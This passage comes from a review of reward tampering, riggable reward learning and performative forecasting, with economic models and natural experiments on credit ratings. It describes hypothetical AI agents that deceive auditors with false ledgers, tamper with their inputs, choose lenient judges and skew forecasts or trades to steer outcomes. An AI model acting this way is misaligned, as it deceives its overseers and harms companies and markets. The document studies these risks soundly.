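An agent can also influence the feedback that trains the reward function. Developers often train a reward function on people's judgments because a good one is hard to write by hand. If they train it on auditors' opinions, an AI system that persuades an auditor to accept a doubtful treatment also changes what the function will reward in future. The 2019 version of the paper put this "feedback tampering" in its own category. The 2021 revision counts it as a form of tampering with the reward function, because it also changes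 that function.

Finally, the agent can tamper with the input instead of the standards or the auditor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Similarly, an accountant can falsify the ledger so that the auditor applies the correct standard to false information. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks could learn to care for others, treats both falsifying a report and hiding an observation as input tampering. In an audit, these might be forging an invoice and failing to disclose a debt.

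An agent that fools its own sensors loses information it needs, which makes input tampering less attractive. This protection disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate inputs. An AI accountant could keep an accurate ledger for its own use and show the auditor a false one.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. In another version, it covers its camera with pictures of diamonds and walks to the goal area.

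Some undeserved rewards involve no tampering. If the standards permit a misleading accounting treatment and the AI system uses it, the standards, the auditor and the ledger are all as the designer expected. The designer chose a poor reward function, and the system is gaming it.

### A diagram of the audit

A causal influence diagram shows which things can affect which others. It has a square for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows run to the square from the things the agent knows when it decides.

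For the AI accountant, the square represents what the system writes, including the accounts and its answers to the auditor's questions. A dotted arrow runs to the square from a circle for the company's true finances this year. Solid arrows run from the finances and the square to a circle for the evidence the auditor sees, since she compares the accounts with bank statements. Another arrow runs from the square to a circle for her interpretation of the standards, because the system's answers may affect how she reads the rules. Arrows run from the evidence and her interpretation to her opinion, and from her opinion to both the diamond, which is the system's reward, and the interest rate that lenders charge the company next year.

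Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward.

| Variable | Can the decision affect it? | Can it affect the reward? | Incentive to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True finances this year | No | Yes | Ruled out |
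| Evidence the auditor sees | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Her interpretation of the standards | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Interest rate next year | Yes | No | Ruled out |

The system would earn more if the finances were better, but it can't change them by writing accounts. Under an earlier definition, it would still have an incentive to change them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Conversely, a clean opinion may well lower the interest rate, but the system earns nothing from this side effect.

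The formal definition compares two rewards. U is the reward when the AI system makes its best decision, and U_{X_d} is the reward when it makes the same decision but one variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The system has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal strategy, some d makes the expected values of U and U_{X_d} different. For example, X could be the evidence an auditor sees. If the system submits its usual accounts but the auditor sees the evidence that different accounts would have produced, and this changes the chance of a clean opinion, then the system has an incentive to control the evidence.

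A diagram can rule out such an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists. A path in the diagram means only that some set of probabilities consistent with the arrows would create the incentive. If the auditor approves every client, the arrows are still there, but the system gains nothing by influencing her. Even a real incentive may be harmless, because honest accounts reach the reward through the same arrows as doctored ones.

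A causal influence diagram can rule out an incentive only if its arrows are right. If the designer forgot that the system answers the auditor's questions, the test would wrongly show that the system has no incentive to change her interpretation. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) warn in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that real agents may find influences the designer left out. They cite a demonstration that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to take over its own reward.

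The 2019 paper also applies its diagrams to a question-answering system. If a respected system forecasts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The diagram has a path from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward, so the system could have an incentive to cause bankruptcies. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on past events, which leaves no such path, but one would appear if a developer kept training the model on the outcomes of forecasts that people had read.

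If the ground truth is a credit rating, an AI could influence it by at least two paths, one through lenders and one through the agency's analysts. A designer would need data to find out which path has the larger effect.

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent may be able to choose who defines its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while they act. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so adopting it earns the child a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

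If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable because the goal depends on the environment, and the agent's actions affect only what it learns about the goal.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the expected result of its learning. The child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. It would do so even if asking her lost it a point, because 9 is still more than 1. This is odd, because asking the father would then give a higher score if the goal were banker (10 against 9) and also if it were doctor (1 against 0).

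In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it, because the choice of parent determines the goal whenever the parents disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show why this weaker property isn't enough. An agent is rewarded for winning, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% with or without the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

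Choosing an auditor works in much the same way. Suppose an AI system advises a company on which firm to hire. If any competent firm would give the same opinion on the same accounts, the system can't influence the result. If it knows that one firm is lenient, it can rig the result. If the firms disagree but the system can't tell which is more lenient, it can't raise the expected chance of a clean opinion, although the opinion in a given year may still depend on its choice.

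Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid of 12 squares. Each agent took its goal, banker or doctor, from whichever parent it reached first, and weighted the two goals equally if it had reached neither. Money gave a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct goal. The table compares the agent's reward by its own goal, its reward by the correct goal, and the most it could have earned by the correct goal.

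| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | By its own goal | By the correct goal | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask neither and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
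| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows how the parents would disagree, it wastes four moves walking to the mother for an answer it could already predict. When both would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because an answer would replace its uncertainty with the less rewarding goal. An AI accountant might similarly avoid asking the auditor for a ruling that it expects to be unfavourable.

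The agent that asks the nearer parent is the most worrying for an evaluator. It scores 5.2 by its own measure, which looks better than the 5.0 available to an agent that consults the mother, but it earns less than half of that by the correct measure.

### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A forecaster may be able to influence its score just by publishing the forecast, without access to the code, the auditor or the ledger. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q gets the best expected score only by reporting q. The squared error and the log score, which Turtel and colleagues used as rewards, are both strictly proper.

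The guarantee depends on an assumption that users of these rules rarely state. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit version to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast cannot affect the outcome. In its model, a forecaster who reports p believes that the probability of the event will then be f(p), so an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. For every strictly proper scoring rule, the paper finds responses f that have exactly one honest forecast but under which the forecaster expects a higher score from a different report. It also proves that if a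 smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation for particular kinds of response to yes/no forecasts.

The reason is the same trade-off as in the rating model of the previous section: exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate but the outcome more predictable. The lost accuracy costs very little at first, because the score is flat around the honest report, so the forecaster keeps exaggerating until the two effects balance. For squared error, this happens where

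p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

unless the best forecast is 0 or 1. Here f′(p) is the slope of the response, or how many points the probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. The exaggeration is zero only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or is exactly 50%. In the rating model, the slope was 0.2 and the optimal forecast for a weak company was 83.3%. The formula gives an exaggeration of 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, which is indeed the gap between that forecast and the 76.7% of weak companies that the agency downgraded.

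The formula also implies that if the slope is never more than L in size, the best-scoring forecast under squared error misses the true probability by at most L/2. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22L. If L is below 1, there is only one honest forecast, and the best-scoring forecast under squared error is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it. Oesterheld and colleagues found numerically that, for linear responses, forecasters reach these limits when the slope is 0.5 or less.

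A different scoring rule can reduce the problem for yes/no questions. For any L, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a proper rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But with L = 0.5 and a permitted error of one percentage point, their type of rule penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially in this way. They remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half.

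With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum, however high the stakes. When L is small, this minimum grows at least in proportion to L. This limit matters for credit ratings because a forecast of next year's rating has to cover many grades.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated responses. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

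Depending on how readers respond to a forecast, more than one forecast can be honest. In their bank example, readers withdraw money when a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove correct once announced. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected error, 0.09, so an AI system scored this way has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run unlikely. The best-scoring forecast, that a run is certain, is worse than either. By their formula, announcing it raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054.

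### An announced downgrade

As a simpler case, suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p that an agency will downgrade a company, the actual probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the probability of a downgrade is 0.3 plus 0.5 times the forecast, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing 1 instead raises the probability of a downgrade to 0.8. The error is then 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, so the expected squared error falls to 0.20.

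| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the score keeps improving as the forecast rises to 1. Across 1,000 such companies, a forecaster who always announced 1 would cause 200 more downgrades than one who always announced 0.6, and would look like the better forecaster.

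The log score does somewhat better here because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, which makes announcing 1 far too risky. The best announcement under the log score is about 82%, which leads to a downgrade 71% of the time. This announcement is still 11 points too high, and it causes about 112 extra downgrades per 1,000 companies.

A calibration check would catch both forecasters, because predictions made with certainty should not be wrong one time in five. It would not catch a forecaster who announced a 90% chance of a run in the bank example, even though announcing 10% would have been just as accurate and would have prevented most of the runs.

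### When steering counts as tampering

The forecaster who announces 1 may not have tampered with anything, since she published a number and the agency made its own decision.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues define tampering by what the designer intended. A designer assumes, often without saying so, that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent won't edit the reward code or mislead the people who give feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making one of these conditions fail. It tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the input and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes a picture to its camera lens, but not if it turns its head, even though both change what the camera records.

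On this view, the announced downgrade may or may not count as tampering. If lenders react to the forecast and weaken the company, the agency's downgrade still correctly describes the company's credit. The forecaster has caused harm, but she has changed neither the reward function nor the accuracy of its input. If analysts copy the forecast instead, the rating no longer tracks the company's ability to pay. This is input tampering if the designer was using the rating to measure creditworthiness, but it may not be if the designer only wanted to know what the agency would do.

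Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable standard is stricter. It allows the agent to learn about the target but not to affect it, whatever the designer intended. By this standard, the announced downgrade corrupts the score whether it is lenders or analysts who react. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their own test of honesty, but they say that very capable forecasting systems would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all.

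Under the strict view, nobody has to guess at unstated intentions. A developer who trains a forecaster on ratings may never have considered whether analysts would read its output, so there may be no intended condition to consult. The view's weakness is that institutions are supposed to respond to evidence. If an AI accountant finds a missing contract and shows it to the auditor, her opinion may change for the better, but under the strict view this counts the same as showing her a forged one. Few working institutions could meet this standard. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs, and standard-setters, courts and rating agencies all revise their rules.

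The disagreement is smaller than it looks because people need a definition of tampering for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a score measures forecasting skill should use the strict view. In the example, the improvement from 0.24 to 0.20 reflects no skill at predicting downgrades, even if the designer was happy for the forecast to move markets. Someone who has to decide whether to punish or retrain a system needs to know which influences were legitimate, and the strict view doesn't make that distinction.

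### What the models leave out

These models describe what an agent would gain, but none shows that a trained system will try to get it. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly and assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis of tampering to the objective that the designer gives the agent. Whether training produces a system that pursues this objective is a separate problem. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, states that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem.

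A system may also exploit an incentive without understanding it. The agents in the parent experiment learned by basic trial and error to avoid unwelcome answers, although they had no concept of rigging. This is only weak evidence about large language models, since the agents had just 36 states to learn and could repeat the same situation many times. A forecaster of credit ratings would see each company's situation once and wait months for the result.

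The forecast also depends on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the response f and takes it into account. Ordinary retraining does not account for f, so in the downgrade example it would move the forecast towards the honest value of 0.6. A developer who published different forecasts and kept whichever scored best would move the forecast towards 1.

The path test above also covers only a single decision, and the scoring results cover only one forecaster making one forecast. A system that answers millions of questions could have a large combined influence even if no single answer mattered much. It could also use an early forecast to make later ones easier, for example by building a reputation that analysts come to rely on.

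For institutional labels, the largest omission in these models is the institution's own behavior. The audit diagram shows the auditor as a circle that turns evidence into an opinion with fixed probabilities, and the downgrade example reduces the agency and the lenders to the formula 0.3 + 0.5p. Real auditors and agencies have fees to earn and reputations to protect. They may resist an AI system's influence, or welcome it if it saves them work, and they can change how they respond once they notice it.

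## Economic models of ratings and prices that change what they measure

Economists have modelled markets in which a rating or share price affects the company it describes, and borrowers, rating agencies and traders each make their own decisions.

### Soros on reflexivity

*Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, draws on Soros's career as an investor and starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people's views of a situation they are part of never match it perfectly. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on these imperfect views and so change the situation.

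On this account, thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, so causation runs from the world to the mind. The manipulative function is to change the world to one's advantage, so causation runs from the mind to the world. When both operate at once, the facts are no longer an independent check on a belief, because the belief may have helped to produce them. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may then change the speaker's.

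In one of his examples, banks in the 1970s judged the creditworthiness of countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to GDP, which they considered objective. But the banks' own lending improved the ratios, which encouraged them to lend more. The bubble burst in 1982, after the United States raised interest rates. A model trained on the ratios during the boom would have rated these loans as increasingly safe.

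Soros thinks every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of property doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. Cheap loans raise property prices, fewer borrowers default, and lenders relax their standards. Eventually expectations are so far from reality that people start to doubt them, though many keep acting on them for a while. When prices fall, lenders force borrowers to sell, so the bust is usually faster than the boom.

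The obvious objection is that the theory is too loose to test. It allows feedback to bring beliefs and reality closer together or drive them apart, it allows a boom to end at any stage, and it doesn't predict when the reversal will come. It is hard to think of a price history that would contradict it.

Soros partly concedes this. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it, and Soros admits that by this standard his theory is "pseudo-scientific", though he thinks the same of the theory that markets are efficient. He replies that Popper's standard doesn't suit social science, because a proper test has to reproduce the starting conditions, and in a market these include the participants' thoughts, which nobody can observe directly. He also says he tests his conjectures by investing. If his expectations differ from the market price, he bets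 on the difference, and he reconsiders if he loses money. He cites his record, which was good in public markets and poor in private equity.

The reply about starting conditions is partly convincing, but the trading record is weak evidence. It tests particular bets, and a talented investor might have made the same money with a different theory or none. Reflexivity is more useful as the name of a mechanism that may or may not operate in a given market, and finding out whether it does requires specifying who reacts to what. Soros says that much depends on whether economists can model these feedback loops properly. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, sketch one way to build his kind of uncertainty into mathematical models.

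### A formula that changed option prices

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) asks how theories of finance affected the markets they described. His main example is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published in 1973. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. The only input to the formula that traders can't observe fairly directly is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

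In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford call the use of a model performative when it makes the market more like the model, and counterperformative when it makes the market less like it. They think the formula had both effects.

The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in April 1973. On the first day, prices were 30–40% above the formula's, and a trader named Mathew Gladstein phoned Scholes to say his model was a joke. Scholes checked and told him the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options. Prices soon fell towards the formula's level.

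This may have had little to do with the formula. The new exchange replaced private deals with standard contracts and open competition, which would probably have lowered prices anyway. Volatility patterns are better evidence that the formula affected prices. Traders can use the formula in reverse to calculate the volatility that an option's price implies. Volatility is a property of the share, so every option on the same share should imply the same figure. Black sold sheets of calculated prices and told subscribers how to find pairs of options that implied different volatilities, so that they could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Such trades reduce the differences. When the economist Mark Rubinstein tested whether the implied volatilities were equal, he found that they broadly were, perhaps partly because traders were using the formula.

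The formula also inspired "portfolio insurance", a way for large investors to limit their losses by selling more as prices fell. When many investors did this at once, their sales pushed prices down further, which required more sales. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones fell 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, the fall in futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, different options on the same asset have implied different volatilities, contrary to the formula.

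MacKenzie and Bamford acknowledge that nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, raises the more general problem that people create markets by acting on their ideas, so in a trivial sense they "perform" any theory they use. The opposite extreme is the claim that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. MacKenzie calls this claim crude, and the crash counts against it, since thousands of traders used the formula and it still failed.

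Counterperformativity can also come from people who deliberately exploit a model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies let banks download the software that rated packages of loans. Banks could then search, in some cases automatically, for the package that paid the most interest and still got a high rating. Since riskier loans pay more interest, this was much like searching for the riskiest package that would pass. In 2006, S&P assumed default rates for securities backed by subprime mortgages that were reasonable given past experience, but the actual rates were around a hundred times higher.

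### Several accurate ratings for the same company

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013) models a company whose interest rate rises when its rating falls. Some loan contracts require this, and it also happens when a company has to replace short-term debt at the rate lenders now demand. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of companies reported contracts whose terms depended on their ratings.

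In the model, the company's cash flow varies at random. Its shareholders keep paying interest on its debt as long as they expect this to be worthwhile, and default once cash flow falls to a level they have chosen. The agency cares only about accuracy, meaning that each grade must match a fixed range of default probabilities.

If the agency becomes tougher, the company pays more interest at any given cash flow, so its shareholders let it default sooner. Default becomes more likely, which makes the tougher ratings accurate. More lenient ratings may also be accurate, because they reduce the interest the company pays and its shareholders then keep it running for longer.

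An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which the shareholders are doing the best they can given the ratings, and the ratings are accurate given what the shareholders do. Manso proved that there is always a softest equilibrium and a toughest one, though they may be the same. To find the softest, one first supposes that the agency gives the top grade at every level of cash flow. One then works out when the shareholders would default and which ratings would be accurate given that decision, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Starting from the lowest grade instead leads to the toughest. The procedure resembles repeated retraining, and each equilibrium is a kind of stable point.

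A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two different ratings can both be accurate.

| Grade | Accurate if the chance of default is | Chance of default at this grade | The same after slightly bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 10% | 9% | 10.5% |
| B | 10% to 20% | 22% | 23.5% |
| C | Above 20% | 35% | 36.5% |

Before the bad news, the agency can accurately rate the company A or C, but not B, because the interest rate that comes with a B makes default too likely for that grade.

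Now suppose the company has an A rating and mildly bad news raises its chance of default to 10.5%. An A is no longer accurate, so the agency downgrades it to B. The downgrade raises the company's interest rate, which raises its chance of default to 23.5%. The agency then has to downgrade it to C, and its chance of default rises to 36.5%. Of the total increase of 27.5 percentage points, 26 came from the downgrades. This is a "credit cliff", and in some versions of Manso's model the company defaults immediately.

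Manso argues that the rating agency should choose the softest equilibrium because all the equilibria are equally accurate and the softest has the fewest bankruptcies. In his numerical example, where bankruptcy destroys 20% of a company's assets, the expected cost of bankruptcy is 10% of the company's value in the toughest equilibrium and close to zero in the softest.

An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the softest equilibrium, so Manso suggests that the company pay the agency a small fee for as long as the company survives. If the fee is tiny compared with the value of the agency's reputation, the agency will still put accuracy first and will consider the company's survival only when choosing between equally accurate equilibria. This partly defends the usual practice of having borrowers pay for their ratings.

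Real fees may not be small enough. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies are slower to downgrade companies with this kind of debt when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. The effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests favouritism. Without that difference, the slower downgrades could be explained as a sensible effort to avoid a credit cliff.

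An agency can also reach the toughest equilibrium by trying to be careful. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Moody's began testing whether companies could survive the contract terms that a downgrade would trigger. A company may fail this test even though a high rating would be accurate and would keep it in business. S&P had usually ignored such terms, explaining that "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso objects that ignoring them makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical companies with different contracts will default at different times.

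Competition between rating agencies can help or hurt, depending on which rating the loan contract uses. If the interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, only the toughest equilibrium survives, because in any softer one an agency could switch to the tougher standard, push the company closer to default, and make its rival's ratings wrong. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, only the softest equilibrium survives. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

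There is only one equilibrium if the company's interest rate doesn't depend on its rating, or if its cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which percentage changes are random and cash flow doesn't tend back towards an average. Manso found three equilibria in an example where cash flow tends back towards an average, which he considers more realistic. He also assumes that everyone can see the cash flow and that the company can't change it. If shareholders could choose riskier investments, a tough agency might sometimes be better.

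### How a trader with no information can profit by selling

In Manso's model, the agency gains nothing from the damage a downgrade causes. But a trader can gain from a company's losses by selling short, which is selling borrowed shares and buying them back at a lower price. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, show how a short seller could profit by misleading a company's managers.

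Suppose a company is considering a project that would add $10 a share in good conditions and lose $6 a share in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, so the average gain is $2 and the manager would invest without more information. A speculator learns the true conditions 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time he learns nothing, and only he knows when this happens.

Trading takes place in two rounds. In each, the speculator can buy one share, sell one or do nothing, and another trader does one of these at random. A dealer sees the total of their orders but not who placed them, and sets the price at the share's expected value, which here includes only the value of the project. The manager then uses the orders to decide whether to invest.

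If the manager already knew the conditions, an uninformed speculator would lose money by selling in the first round, because his order would lower the price below what he thought the share was worth.

But when the manager learns from the market, the speculator can sell in both rounds, just as he would if he had bad news. If the orders reveal that he sold, the manager cancels the project and the share price falls to zero.

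| What the random trader does | Probability | Result | Speculator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells or does nothing in the first round | 2/3 | The dealer detects the sale at once, so the speculator sells at $0 | $0 |
| Buys in the first round but not the second | 2/9 | He sells the first share at $3.67, then the manager cancels the project | $3.67 |
| Buys in both rounds | 1/9 | He sells at $3.67 and $2, and the company invests | $1.67 on average |

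His average gain is $1.00. If he waited until the second round to trade, he would gain only $0.89 on average, so he sells straight away.

About $0.56 of the dollar comes from the speculator selling the first share for more than he thinks it is worth. The dealer sets that price at $3.67 instead of $2 because the second round may reveal information that saves the company from a bad project, but the speculator knows he has no such information. The other $0.44 comes from making the manager more likely to cancel a project that is good on average.

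The same trick fails with buying. Suppose the project would lose $14 a share in bad conditions, so it loses $2 on average and the manager will invest only after good news. An uninformed speculator who buys may persuade the manager to invest, but he then owns shares in a company with a bad project. He has also paid too much, because the price included the value of information that he knows doesn't exist. A misled manager makes worse decisions whichever way the speculator trades, and only a short seller gains from that. Goldstein and Guembel proved that an uninformed speculator can never profit in equilibrium by buying in the first round.

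Manipulation by selling works only if the share price influences the manager's decision to invest. In the $10 and $6 example, it works if the speculator is informed more than 40% of the time. Below that, the manager may reasonably invest despite the selling. Traders who are never informed can't profit from this strategy, because they would sometimes sell while the speculator was buying on good news. The strategy also requires at least two rounds of trading and a dealer who can't see who is trading. A speculator who already owned many shares might lose more on them than he gained from the manipulation.

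The result about buying depends on the assumption that a higher price affects the company only by misleading its manager. But Soros points out that a company can issue new shares at an inflated price and improve its earnings per share, at least for a while. If a high price does help the company, someone who owns its shares may gain by pushing the price up. Someone with a separate bet that the project will go ahead may also gain by pushing the price up, even if the shares then fall.

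### Applying the models to AI systems

Manso's model applies to an AI system that publishes default forecasts if lenders use them to set interest rates. Several different forecasts for the same company may then be accurate. Manso's agency has no preference among them, but an AI rewarded for low squared error would prefer the one with the lowest expected error. In the table of grades, before the bad news, the expected squared error is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.08 if the AI forecasts 9% and lenders treat the company as an A, and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 if it forecasts 35% and they treat the company as a C. The forecast with the lower error also happens to be better for the company.

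If a C grade made default certain, however, the AI could get a perfect score by forecasting 100% and ruining the company. A tiny bonus for survival, like Manso's fee, would not prevent this, because the bonus would have to outweigh the improvement in the score. Here that means at least 0.09 for each company that survived, and a bonus that large might lead the AI to understate risks.

If traders adopt the AI's method instead of just reading its forecasts, the history of the option formula is a closer comparison. The method may look more accurate as more people use it, then fail suddenly because they all trade the same way.

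Goldstein and Guembel's model applies to an AI trading system if the system can sell short and trade anonymously, and if company managers learn from the market. A good record makes manipulation easier because others will assume that the system's sales reflect real information. Experiments are needed to find out whether trading systems learn to manipulate markets. A manipulative system would be hard to detect from its results, because a company that cancels a project never finds out whether it would have succeeded.

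Attempts to manipulate a market can make its prices more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants to push a price towards a target that other traders are unsure of. Informed traders can make money by betting against the manipulator, so more people become informed, and prices can be more accurate on average. This is reassuring for a developer who uses prediction-market prices as ground truth, but only if other traders can get good information and have enough money to act on it.

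An AI system that advises a rating agency also fits Manso's model if the agency follows its advice. If its developer trained it to match past ratings, it will tend to repeat whichever equilibrium the agency was already in, and those ratings would not show that a softer one was possible. If several agencies rely on the same system, they may change their ratings together, and Manso's results about competition would no longer apply, because those results assume that each agency can act alone. If borrowers can use the system too, they can try different ways of presenting their debts until one gets the rating they want, as banks did with the agencies' own software before 2008.

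## Natural experiments on credit ratings, audit opinions and court decisions

Models like Manso's show how a rating could change the company it describes, but not how large the effect is. The effect is hard to measure because labels and facts are usually correlated. Companies with poor ratings default more often than companies with good ones, and this would be true whether the ratings caused some of the defaults or only predicted them.

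Researchers can separate a label's effect on an outcome from its ability to predict that outcome when something changes the label for reasons unrelated to the underlying fact. In such a natural experiment, they compare people or organisations whose label changed with similar ones whose label did not. A change in Moody's rating scale provided one natural experiment, and the way courts assign bail judges provides another. Audit opinions probably offer none, so researchers studying them have had to make stronger assumptions. All of these studies concern human institutions, and they measure how strongly a label or decision affects an outcome, not how an AI behaves.

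### Moody's changes its scale

For decades Moody's rated US cities, counties and school districts on a separate scale. The municipal scale measured how likely a borrower was to need extraordinary support from a higher level of government to avoid default. The global scale, for companies and countries, measured the losses investors should expect. In March 2010 Moody's announced that it would move municipal bonds to the global scale. Over four weeks in April and May, it raised ratings by up to three notches (steps on the scale) on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion. Moody's said the change did not reflect any difference in the borrowers' credit quality. Ratings already under review stayed under review, so ordinary upgrades were not mixed in with the change of scale.

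Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared the borrowers that Moody's upgraded with those it left alone because their ratings already matched the global scale. They used new bond issues from the three years before and the three years after the recalibration. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change over time in one group from the change in the other. This removes any permanent difference between the groups and any national trend that affects both equally.

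Moody's ratings of the upgraded group rose by 0.51 notches more than its ratings of the other group, on a 22-step scale. S&P, which had only one scale, rated the same bonds, and its ratings of the two groups did not diverge significantly. This is a good check because S&P would probably have noticed if the upgraded borrowers had become safer.

Interest rates on new bonds fell by about 0.4 percentage points more for the upgraded borrowers, in a sample where the average rate was 2.8%. The amount they borrowed rose by about 22% more. Local government employment grew about 6% more in the year of the recalibration, private employment about 3% more, and total wages about 10% more. The new private jobs were mostly in shops, restaurants, health and education, which depend on local spending, while manufacturing employment did not change significantly. In the published version, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira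 (2017) estimate that each extra dollar of local government spending raised local income by $1.90, at a cost of $20,000 a year per job.

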